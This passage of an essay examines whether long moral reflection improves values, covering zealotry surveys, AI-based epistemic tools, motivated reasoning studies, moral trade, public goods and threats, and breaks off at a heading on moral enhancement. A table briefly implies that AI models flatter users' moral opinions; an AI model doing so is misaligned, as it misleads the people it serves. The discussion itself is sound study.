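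Althaus and colleagues judge that zeal was a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of mass violence since 1800. They think zeal could survive reflection because a person's idealized values depend partly on the kind of person they wish to be, and a zealot may wish to be more devout and unwavering. They imagine a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed, and who then obtains a superintelligent AI that serves his deeper wishes. To accept the truth, he would have to see his life's work as a series of pointless atrocities. The AI might conclude that he would prefer a world remade to fit his beliefs.

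The example is speculative, since nobody has seen what a zealot would conclude after centuries of patient discussion. Some extremists do change their minds, as Althaus and colleagues accept. John Templeton Foundation's *Devotion without fanaticism* observes that serious reflection often undermines certainty, and that fanaticism attracts people because it restores it. If so, zealots who reflected would often become less zealous, and they might refuse to reflect for that reason.

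Malevolence may be harder to cure, because a person who enjoys cruelty needn't hold any false belief that an argument could correct. In a 2024 post included in Aldred's reading list, Althaus named both malevolence and zeal as human traits that may resist a long reflection. In the LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of the essay's authors suggests that a mere conqueror like Genghis Khan, by contrast, would in principle be open to reflection and compromise.

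Althaus and colleagues also tried to measure how common the most frightening attitudes are. They surveyed 3,082 people in six countries and analyzed the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. They counted only people who agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people forever, who chose "forever" when asked separately how long the worst people should suffer, and who said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves such a fate. Between 11 and 14 percent qualified in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These figures suggest that a worldwide deliberation would include some people whose values terrify nearly everyone else. They don't show that a tenth of humanity would create a hell, because the samples weren't representative and people answer bizarre hypothetical questions carelessly.

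In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociologist argued that danger also comes from confident, systematic worldviews that seem rational and benevolent. The sociologist cited Indonesia, where the United States supported anti-communist purges that killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965 and 1966. A co-author of the essay replied that the killings betrayed liberal principles and came from fanatical anti-communism. Another commenter observed that Marxists defend their own record in the same way. The exchange matters because long argument can produce the doctrine that later zealots refuse to question, especially if they discuss it only with people who agree.

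### Unfamiliar conclusions and restraint

Some conclusions that once seemed extreme were right, and a rule against surprising conclusions would have excluded them. New Humanist's *Who are you calling a fanatic* traces the charge that American abolitionists were fanatics to Edmund Burke's criticism of abstract political reasoning, and notes that some abolitionists adopted the insult. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham used utilitarian arguments to defend legalizing sex between men, in an essay he never published because it was so far from common opinion.

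These examples show that strangeness is a poor reason to reject a conclusion, but they don't show that strange conclusions are usually right. The case for abolition was also easier to check. Enslaved people could say that they wanted to be free, and countries could end slavery and see whether the predicted ruin followed. Nobody can ask the inhabitants of A and C which population is better overall, and if a civilization filled space with the wrong kind of mind, there might be no one left to point out the mistake.

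Reflection can also supply reasons for restraint. In the 18th century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. His rule has problems. If a million people each ignore a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, about ten of them die. But Buffon reached it by thinking hard about gambles, and modern philosophers came to defend limits on value in the same way. Pluralists can likewise argue that a theory with one rule is simple because it leaves things out.

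A society could also let people follow arguments wherever they lead without acting on every conclusion. The commenter who described the hedonium probes suggests not optimizing too hard for any set of values. Humanity could begin with changes that almost nobody considers wrong, such as ending poverty, then make further changes gradually and see what happens. The commenter also raises the possibility of judging all future changes by the values of 2026, but admits that past civilizations with such a rule would have kept wives obedient to their husbands.

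Restraint would reassure most people who fear where reflection leads, but it favors some moral views over others. If a society devotes 1 percent of its resources to what totalists value most, people with common-sense values may be delighted with the rest, but totalists, for whom value grows in proportion to the resources used, would lose almost everything they hoped for.

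## Whether better reasoning improves values or only competence

Thinking might make people better at achieving their aims without changing those aims. People who fear extreme conclusions assume that thinking changes what people want. Tools that help people find the truth and work together would help a charity find the cheapest way to prevent malaria, but they would also help a cartel smuggle cocaine more safely. Whether such tools are an improvement on a given moral view depends on what everybody else is trying to do.

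In the opening model, V = s × e × (1 − d) − h, greater competence for everyone raises e, the rate at which a view's holders achieve their aims. It also raises h, the harm that others do by the view's standards. Suppose that animal advocates have 10 percent of the influence and achieve their aims at a rate of 0.4, and that everyone else farms animals in ways that do 0.1 of harm by the advocates' standards. With no delay, V is 0.04 − 0.1, or −0.06. If everyone becomes twice as competent, the advocates run better campaigns, but the farms produce twice as much meat, and V falls to 0.08 − 0.2, or −0.12.

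More generally, if competence multiplies e and h by the same factor, it multiplies V by that factor too, so results improve for views that were already doing well and worsen for the rest. The advocates gain only if something else also changes. If their share of influence rises to 20 percent as well, and the harm shrinks in line with everyone else's share, V is about −0.02, which is better than where they started.

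Chicken farming fits the pessimistic version fairly well. In 2014, Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues gave the same feed to chickens from breeding lines of 1957, 1978 and 2005. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 birds about 4.2. Breeders achieved this growth through careful measurement and good statistics, but many of the fast-growing birds have trouble walking.

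### What the tools would do

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools for collective epistemics that developers could build with AI now or soon.

| Tool | How it would work | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | AI adds a short correction to misleading content anywhere online, if a large majority of readers would find it helpful | Beliefs about facts, since few notes on a disputed moral claim would win such a majority |
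| Rhetoric highlighting | AI underlines loaded language, fallacies and misused citations | Beliefs about facts, and some values, since moral appeals often use loaded language |
| Reliability tracking | AI scores public figures on their past claims, predictions and promises | Beliefs about facts and about whom to trust |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Testers rank AI models on bias, flattery, manipulation and how well their confidence matches their accuracy | Mainly beliefs about facts, but also values if models stop flattering their users' moral opinions |
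| Provenance tracing | Readers follow a claim back through its citations to the original data | Beliefs about facts, since a basic moral principle has no original data |

The first tool extends a system that the social network X already uses. Forethought estimates that a good AI-written note would cost between 1 and 10 cents per post, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Highlighting rhetoric in everything one person reads would cost at least a dollar an hour at 2025 prices, and possibly hundreds of dollars.

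Rhetoric highlighting seems the most likely of the five to affect values, and its effect might be uneven. A tool that underlines "murder" in an animal advocate's leaflet should also underline "protein production" in an industry report, but euphemisms are harder to detect than outraged language. If the tool misses them, it will favor existing practices.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) also proposes some tools that bear more directly on values. One is an AI coach that asks Socratic questions to help people understand themselves. Another is a "guardian angel" that warns people when they are about to do something they might regret. It would go by each person's own standards, so the same program could warn a lapsing vegetarian about a hamburger and a farmer about selling calves too cheaply. Forethought accepts that very deep disagreements about values might remain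 even if all these tools worked.

Its main hope is instead to change people's incentives. When people expect honesty and investigate suspected lies, lying is usually a bad strategy and most public information becomes reliable, whereas liars lose little when people expect lies. Forethought calls healthy epistemic conditions "robustly good", partly because they make it harder to gain power by deceiving people. That is a benefit on a wide range of views, since hardly anyone wants to live under a dictator with different values. But a society can be honest about its cruelties, as when American slave traders advertised their auctions in newspapers.

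### How the tools could backfire

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* also examines how AI could make people's understanding worse. Some of the damage it describes is accidental. The world may change too fast for anyone to follow, plausible but false text may multiply faster than people can check it, and people who let AI think for them may lose the ability to think for themselves. An early tool that the public trusts may also be hard to replace with a better one. Other damage is deliberate, such as tailored propaganda, or surveillance that makes people afraid to express their thoughts. Forethought expects good and bad trends to reinforce themselves, because people who reason well can recognize better tools more easily, and the text that today's models produce becomes training data for later ones.

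Most of these are ways the tools could fail, but the competence objection applies even if they succeed. The essay comes closest to this objection when it discusses whose epistemics would improve. A powerful elite might keep an accurate picture of the world for itself and leave everyone else confused. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that once AI does most research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong tools quickly. In that case, e could rise much sooner for the rich than for their critics.

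Drescher (2020) asked the Effective Altruism Forum *How might better collective decision-making backfire?* before investing much work in a new project, software for building shared forecasts. Drescher's intuition was that few goals were as robustly good as better collective decision-making, but several answers suggested otherwise. Drescher observed that unscrupulous people can use every method open to ethical people and some others, so they may gain more from a tool that finds the best method. But someone is more likely to expose a conspiracy if it consults more people, and a domineering leader may not want a system that lets followers test the leader's opinions.

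Other participants worried about the harm well-meaning people could do. One thought that better decisions could speed up economic growth, and so increase meat eating and carbon emissions, and could help a group convinced of its own goodness attack a hated minority more effectively. Another feared that better tools could let a well-coordinated society suppress any change in values it disliked, such as growing concern for animals, and so lock in its values early.

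The tools might also change values unintentionally. To put values into a shared model, people have to write them down and usually assign them numbers. Drescher suspected that this would push users toward something like utilitarianism, and that they might come to care more about what they measure. A traditionalist who values loyalty or reverence has reason to object to that shift even if every forecast becomes more accurate.

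Drescher considered promoting the software mainly to charities, research institutes and democratic governments. Another participant agreed that it matters who holds a tool, and cited the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as one in good hands, because its founders presumably meant to donate their money to effective causes. FTX collapsed two years later, and a jury convicted its best-known founder of fraud.

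### Wisdom before technology

In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Tomasik proposes dealing with the problem by changing the order in which abilities develop. He builds on an idea from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted risk-reducing knowledge to advance faster than knowledge that increases risk. Tomasik would favor philosophy, social science and cooperative institutions over faster computers. He imagines medieval people developing technology so quickly that they were about to build general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of added wisdom. Slower progress toward AI would also give rival developers time to bargain, so people who want to prevent suffering might obtain safeguards that would be skipped in a race.

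Tomasik accepts much of the objection that wisdom and technology can't be separated. Education produces engineers as well as philosophers, and better forecasting indirectly speeds up technology and could help armies. If only the most thoughtful people slow down, the least thoughtful will reach powerful technology first. But his proposal only requires choosing options that add more wisdom relative to technology. A degree in physics and philosophy probably does better on this measure than one in electrical engineering.

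AI may be shifting the balance in the wrong direction. Developers can train it most easily in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, but a computer can't check a theory of population ethics. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* applies Tomasik's idea to AI and suggests that developers advance its ability to work out what is true ahead of its other abilities.

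Tomasik also describes two cases in which more wisdom leaves someone worse off. In one, a Stone Age tribe wants to keep the Earth in its natural state and another wants to develop it. The first tribe gets its way by default if both remain ignorant, but the second may succeed if both become wiser.

The other case concerns shelters that would help civilization recover from a near-extinction. Suppose ten people support them, one opposes them, and the work done is proportional to the difference, which is 9. If education raises the numbers to 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents, the difference becomes 900. The opponents are still one eleventh of the total, but a hundred times as much of the work they oppose gets done. Tomasik regards such cases as exceptions, because wiser tribes could agree on modest development with protected areas instead of fighting a war. His confidence therefore depends on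 how willing people are to compromise.

### Good reasoners and inconvenient facts

People might also use better reasoning to defend what their side already believes. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* by showing 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary study. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, and it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (75 percent) than of those without it (84 percent), but people who look only at the largest number, 223, may conclude that gun control increases crime.

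Some of Kahan's participants saw results like these for a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and others saw them for a skin cream. With the cream, people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. With the ban, numerical skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's party. People whose politics matched the correct answer were more likely to find it than people whose politics didn't, by 25 percentage points among those with low numerical skill and 45 points among those with high skill.

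If this result held generally, teaching people to reason could make political conflict worse, but most attempts to repeat it have failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand ran the test with 2,355 people and five political topics in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). People were about 9 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numerical skill helped just as much when the answer didn't suit them. The paper also lists ten earlier attempts by other teams, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

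Overall, the evidence suggests that skilled reasoners get closer to the facts even on divisive topics, though they keep some bias toward their own side. That is encouraging for collective epistemics, but someone can interpret the crime data correctly and still care more about the right to carry a gun than about the crime rate, or the reverse. Tools for checking claims also do little for people who don't want to check them. A commenter on Forethought's essay thinks motivation may be most of the problem, because people who feel threatened often use beliefs to show loyalty to a group.

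### Ethics professors and students

If moral reasoning improves people, professional ethicists should behave unusually well. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and staying in touch with one's mother. It checked some of the answers against records of what people had done. The ethicists held somewhat stricter views, but they did not behave significantly better than both other groups on any issue. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) had already reported this result.

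The gap between opinion and conduct was widest on meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten it at their previous evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the non-philosophers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019) describes a later survey of 417 German-speaking professors by Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner, which also found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. The exception was meat, which these ethicists disapproved of more and reported eating less.

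Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see their results as a challenge to the idea that reasoning has much power over moral behavior. The challenge is limited, because many of the questions concern small matters and nobody knows how the ethicists would have behaved if they had gone into another field.

An experiment with students is more encouraging. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 philosophy students to read about and discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. Campus receipts showed that the share of larger food purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. The class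 may have taught students facts about farms as well as arguments, so it isn't clear which changed their minds. The students also discussed a moral question directly, which people wouldn't have to do to use a citation-checking tool.

General education seems to have some effect on moral attitudes, though its size is in dispute. Charlotte Cavaille and John Marshall (2019) studied reforms in five Western European countries that kept pupils in school longer, and found that people who had to stay at least an extra year were less opposed to immigration later in life. But Bram Lancee and Oriane Sarrasin (2015) followed young people in Switzerland and found that most of the difference in attitudes between education groups came from who chose to continue studying. Schools also pass on the values of the people who run them, so even a clear effect would not show that better reasoning caused it.

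### When sharing information makes beliefs worse

A society can fail to benefit from good reasoning because of who talks to whom. Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds*, simulated groups of 100 people trying to discover which of two claims is true. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, which on average has a 59 percent chance of pointing to the truth, so about 41 people start out favoring the false claim. Everyone is honest and revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. At each meeting, one person gives another their best evidence for one of the claims, choosing the claim with probability proportional to how much they believe it.

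When people met at random and shared a lot of evidence at each meeting, the group reached the truth. When they strongly preferred partners who already agreed with them, sharing that much split the group into two confident camps, and the group did worse than if people had shared only a little. This happened because people who are very sure of a claim rarely choose a partner who could correct them. By a simple calculation, three typical pieces of evidence for the wrong claim make a person 75 percent sure of it, and ten make them 97 percent sure.

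The damage is relative, since even under the worst conditions the simulated people usually ended up somewhat closer to the truth than they began. They also treat each piece of evidence as if it had reached them by chance, and don't allow for a partner who favors one claim mostly passing on evidence for it. Reasoners who corrected for this would be harder to mislead. But real people are hardly more careful, so the result still gives some reason to prefer tools that work across political lines, as community notes do, to tools that only give everyone more to read.

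### When moral disputes rest on facts

Better epistemics helps a moral view most when its opponents share its values but are wrong about the facts. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how moral concern expands, 75 percent of American adults said they usually bought products from animals that had been treated humanely. The institute estimates that about 99 percent of American farm animals live on factory farms. Most of those shoppers must be wrong, and tracing a package of chicken back to its farm could show them that.

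In the example of the animal advocates, doubling everyone's competence lowered V from −0.06 to −0.12. If honest labels also changed what shoppers bought enough to cut the harm by 30 percent, from 0.2 to 0.14, the advocates would be no worse off than before. They would gain from any larger reduction. The shoppers would also gain by their present values, because they already wanted humane meat. The main losers would be companies that profited from the mistake.

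There may be many opportunities of this kind. Kahan and colleagues themselves stress that very few facts become symbols of group loyalty; Americans don't divide along party lines over antibiotics, for example. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found very little partisan disagreement even across many contentious scientific issues, and better reasoners were generally more likely to accept the science.

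One way to tell whether a dispute depends on facts is to ask each side what it would want if the other side's factual claims were true. Two legislators may both want fewer overdose deaths and disagree only about whether supervised injection rooms prevent them. Good evidence could settle their dispute, and both would welcome it. A Catholic who opposes euthanasia may oppose it even if no patient ever felt pressured to die, so better evidence about pressure wouldn't resolve that disagreement. Similarly, a shopper who knows how chickens are raised and doesn't mind can use better reasoning to find cheaper chicken.

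## Whether moral certainty makes compromise harder

Two groups that agree about how chickens live but still disagree about farming them can try to compromise. One worry is that moral reflection would make them less willing to do so. People who are unsure of their values have a reason to tolerate and bargain with people who hold other views, since those views might be right. If reflection made everyone confident, they would lose this reason to compromise.

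A small model shows how this could lead to conflict. Two parties are dividing a region of space. Each thinks resources are worth something only if people use them according to the correct moral view, which is either its own or the other party's. They can split the region equally or fight over all of it, which destroys a fifth of the resources. Each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning.

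If the two parties split the region, half of it is sure to serve the correct view, so each values the split at 0.5. Suppose each is 60 percent confident of its own view. Each then thinks the party with the correct view would win a fight with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent. Allowing for the damage, fighting is worth only 0.43, so both accept the split. At 99 percent confidence, fighting is worth 0.56, so both prefer to fight.

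| Each party's confidence in its own view | Value of splitting | Value of fighting if each expects a 70% chance of winning | Value of fighting if each expects a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 81% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

In this model, moral confidence alone doesn't lead to a fight. If two parties each think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, at least one is too optimistic. If both know that one of them would win 70 percent of the time, a 70–30 split is better for both than fighting, however sure they are of their values. Nor is moral doubt enough to make a party share. A party that is 60 percent confident in its values and could take the whole region without a fight would value that at 0.6, so it would not choose to share.

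### Hedging within one mind

Many people feel they should devote some resources to moral views they only partly believe. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that a donor with 40 percent credence in a theory should spend 40 percent of the money as that theory recommends. Under this rule, a donor who becomes 99 percent sure of one theory spends 1 percent as the other theories recommend.

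Nick Bostrom suggested a related approach, the moral parliament, which Newberry and Ord (2021) developed in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory you find plausible has delegates in an imagined parliament, in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and look for compromises before they vote. Newberry and Ord tentatively favor giving each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so that a majority can't ignore everyone else.

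In their example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence in a utilitarian view that counts only human welfare, 30 percent in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 percent in one that counts all animals, and 20 percent in a rule against eating pork. If she follows her favorite theory, she orders the pie, although she is 60 percent sure this is wrong. In a parliament, 40 of the 100 delegates would want the pie. But those 40 think little more than Kira's enjoyment is at stake, so they might trade their votes for support on a question they care about more. If Kira later became 99 percent sure that only humans matter, the other views would have one delegate between them, who would have very little to offer in a trade.

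Splitting resources can also be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor, Jane, who is torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If she gives half her money to a fertility program and half to a contraception program, the two donations cancel out. Bed nets that protect children from malaria have some value on both theories, so Jane does better by both if she funds the nets instead. She can reach this compromise by treating the theories as two people bargaining over her money.

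### Trade between people

Real people waste money in the same way. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives an example in which Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. They agree to give both sums to Oxfam instead, which each considers better than two donations that largely cancel out. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then regards the original donations as equivalent to $500 for her side, so she should accept if a dollar for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as a dollar for gun rights. The same reasoning applies to Christopher and gun control.

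Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the poor but eats meat. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty.

Suppose Victoria would pay up to $1,000 a year for one more vegetarian, and Paul would give up meat if at least $150 a year went to the poor. Any annual donation between $150 and $1,000 then suits both. If Victoria donates 1 percent of her income, which is $400, she gets something worth $1,000 to her, and the poor get $250 more than Paul required.

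Victoria and Paul can trade even if she is certain that animals matter and he is certain that they don't. If Paul began to have doubts, he might give up meat without asking for anything in return, and there would be no trade.

Trade also differs from hedging because, as Ord points out, traders have a default, which is what would happen without a deal, while one person choosing under moral uncertainty has no equivalent. A view's influence on Paul's own choices depends on how likely he thinks it is, but Victoria's influence over him depends on what she owns and what she would do without a deal, so she would still have her $400 even if everyone else became certain that she was wrong about animals.

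Certainty can make moral trade easier or harder, depending on what a person is certain about. If Paul agrees to give up meat in a trade with Victoria, she has to trust that he is keeping to the deal and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. A person who is convinced that lying and breaking promises are always wrong is therefore a good trading partner. A consequentialist is usually harder to trust, because most forms of consequentialism require breaking a deal when doing so has better results and nobody can enforce it. But someone who believes that an act is forbidden can't offer it in a trade. A doctor who thinks euthanasia is murder won't perform it in return for a donation, however large.

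Moral trade is rare today, apart from politicians exchanging votes. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match Democratic and Republican donations and send both to charity. It closed before making any trades, presumably because of legal questions about political donations.

### How much there is to gain

The gains from compromise could be enormous if different groups want different things. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people have common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the society they want and leave all the other reachable galaxies to the minority. The Milky Way contains less than a billionth of the stars that civilization could affect, so both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Groups can also trade if some care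 more than others about having resources soon or are more willing to take risks.

Sometimes two groups with different moral views can use the same resources to get what each values. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such views resource-compatible.

Two views that are both linear in resources usually have much less to gain from compromise, because a small part of the universe is never enough for either. Suppose a hedonist and a lover of freedom control one galaxy each. If they find a society that is nearly perfect by both standards and build it in both galaxies, each gets almost twice as much value as before, which is the most that two such traders can gain. If the best compromise is only 60 percent as good as each one's ideal, they gain 20 percent. If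 it is less than half as good, each does better by building its own ideal in its own galaxy.

Similar views can be especially hard to combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Annie and Bob, who both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, and Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob probably have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, since nobody can devote the same act of worship exclusively to two gods. So reflection could reduce the gains from trade by making people's views more similar while leaving some disagreement, as with two hedonists who disagree about which experiences are best.

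MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that reflection with superintelligent help might make linear views much more common. If so, reflection could make compromise harder even if it left everyone morally uncertain, because fewer people would be content with only the Milky Way. This seems a more serious danger than moral certainty.

### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear views can gain much more from a different kind of deal, the joint funding of moral public goods, which Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor describe in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but that few would pay for alone.

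In their example, a million people own one galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy full of simulated copies of themselves at 1,000, a galaxy full of happy civilizations at 1, and other people's copies at nothing. If they act separately, they all make copies of themselves, and each gets a value of 1,000. If they all agree to create happy civilizations instead, each gets a value of 1 from every galaxy, or 1,000,000 in total. Everyone considers this result a thousand times better, although nobody has become less selfish or less sure of what they want.

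The deal works only if there are enough people to make up for how little each one values the shared good. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor also consider a world with $100 trillion and 10 billion people, each of whom values copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good. The table shows how they would spend the money.

| Who decides | Basic needs and comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
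|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Each person would still prefer that everyone else pay, so voluntary agreements may fail. Governments solve this problem with taxes. Forethought expects advanced AI to make contracts cheaper and more reliable, but people might still avoid contributing, even by altering their own minds to stop valuing the shared good.

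The result also depends on what people want. Many people today seem to give away a fixed fraction of their income however much good each dollar does, and coordination wouldn't change how they divide their money. Others might join a smaller group. If a nationalist values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as the worldwide good, a deal with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much to them as a deal with all 10 billion people. Forethought also accepts that a coalition might agree on something terrible, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

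Such deals need people to share some values while differing in others. If reflection brought everyone to the same view, they would have no need to trade. If it left each person with a single precise aim of their own in place of a mixture of concerns, they would have no shared goal to support. Many people now care a little about strangers and nature as well as their own projects, and reflection that treated these weaker concerns as mistakes would remove the basis for the deal.

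### Threats

The ability to bargain also allows threats. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, he would probably prefer that she had never been involved.

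A few threats could outweigh all the gains from trade. Suppose trade raises the good in the future from 50 units to 90 by Bob's standards, but people use one unit of resources to carry out threats. If Bob thinks a unit used to cause suffering does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good, the future is worth 90 − 100, or −10, to him, which is much worse than the original 50.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favor trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires sacrifices, but they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. Superintelligence might make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help honest traders, but the same technology could make Alice's threats more believable. Reflection might put Bob in more danger by making him care more about animals, because Alice could then demand more from him. If reflection also makes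 him morally unwilling to threaten anyone, he may lose resources to people who still make threats.

### What moral conviction does today

Surveys show that people resist compromise on issues they regard as moral. The psychologist Linda Skitka measures moral conviction by asking how far a person's position on an issue reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong. In experiments she published with Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis in 2005, people with strong moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them. Groups discussing issues they regarded as moral also had more trouble agreeing on a procedure for settling their differences.

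The political scientist Timothy Ryan tested whether moral conviction makes people less willing to compromise in three studies published in 2017. In the first, 214 students and 413 online workers gave their opinions on five issues, including Social Security and same-sex marriage, then judged a specific compromise on each. After Ryan allowed for how extreme people's opinions were and how important they thought the issue was, the same person's approval of compromise was about 12 to 15 points lower on a 100-point scale when their moral conviction about an issue was strongest than when they had none. Holding an extreme opinion made a difference of about 19 points.

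Ryan then asked about 1,300 Americans to choose between two candidates who shared their position on Social Security, one of whom was more willing to negotiate. Strong moral conviction reduced support for the negotiator, relative to the other candidate, by about 11 points. In the third study, people could accept up to $4, but an organization on the other side of the Social Security debate would then receive up to $5. Depending on the organization, between 44 and 65 percent took nothing. People with strong moral convictions were more likely to refuse, though this result was borderline significant. Refusing can be reasonable for someone who thinks the organization does harm, because giving up $4 keeps $5 from it.

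These studies are reasonable evidence that moral conviction makes political compromise harder, but they are correlational. Moral conviction is also not the same as confidence after careful thought. Ryan thinks moral convictions come mostly from intuition and emotion, while a philosopher might be 99 percent sure of a theory without being angry at people who reject it.

How people reflect may matter more than how sure they become. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults, who read arguments against new technologies such as crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. Moral and nonmoral arguments both persuaded people, but moral arguments also made them see the issue in more moral terms and lowered their willingness to compromise. Nonmoral arguments made them see it in less moral terms. This is a problem for moral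 deliberation, which consists largely of moral arguments. But the Republicans and Democrats who spent a weekend deliberating near Dallas came to dislike each other less, so balanced information and good moderators may prevent some of these effects.

### How reflection could help

Who would win a fight is a factual question, so better forecasting can prevent fights between people who will never agree about morality. With accurate forecasts, both parties in the opening example would prefer a split even if each were 99 percent confident in its moral view. Reflection can also settle other factual disputes, which leaves people with less to bargain over.

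Governments that are certain of their values can still have reason to compromise if they don't know who will win. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* observes that the United States and China are unsure which of them will lead in AI, so both could gain from a deal that guarantees each some future influence. They would have to agree early, because a country that is clearly winning has much less reason to sign.

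Superintelligent advisers could also find bargains that people miss. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine enormous numbers of AI delegates searching for deals that benefit everyone. Reflection would help the delegates by showing what each person cares about most and what that person could easily give up. Paul might never have offered to stop eating meat if he hadn't noticed how little he would miss it.

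Reflection may also make people less certain, if they take disagreement among equally careful thinkers seriously. A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a similar point, asking whether misplaced moral confidence would fade as intelligence grows. The reply was that blackmail could still be a problem. Disagreement among careful thinkers is also less troubling for some anti-realists, who can see another person's values as different from their own without treating them as evidence.

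### Who loses if compromise fails

Minorities whose wishes are easy to satisfy lose the most when a winner-takes-all contest replaces bargaining. Suppose a religious community with 5 percent of the world's power wants only to live by its own rules in one valley. If people bargain, it can get nearly everything it wants, because few others need that valley. In a winner-takes-all contest, it has only a 5 percent chance of getting it. A minority with linear values loses less, because it values a 5 percent chance of all resources as highly as a guaranteed 5 percent share. Compared with having that share, it loses only from the damage done by the contest.

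Democracy doesn't automatically protect minorities. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a majority could ban things that it cares little about but that a minority values highly. Taxes for moral public goods could also make a minority pay for what the majority wants while the minority's own causes receive nothing. Even when people bargain, a group that would do badly without a deal has little bargaining power, and a majority that is sure of its values has no moral doubt to make it more generous.

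Animals, digital minds and future people can't bargain for themselves, so they depend on others to do it. If treating digital minds well takes few resources, a minority that cares about them could pay everyone else to do so. If no such minority has anything to offer, other people's moral doubt may matter a great deal. A farmer who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that chickens matter has some reason to give them more space. If the farmer reflects and becomes certain that chickens don't matter, he or she no longer has that reason.

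## What the dispute over moral enhancement showed

Someone could try to make the farmer kinder instead of arguing about chickens. Moral enhancement means deliberately changing people, by drugs, devices or other means, so that they judge or act better morally. Philosophers have debated it intensely since 2008. Its defenders also hoped to find improvements that people with very different moral views would welcome.

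### The case for changing people

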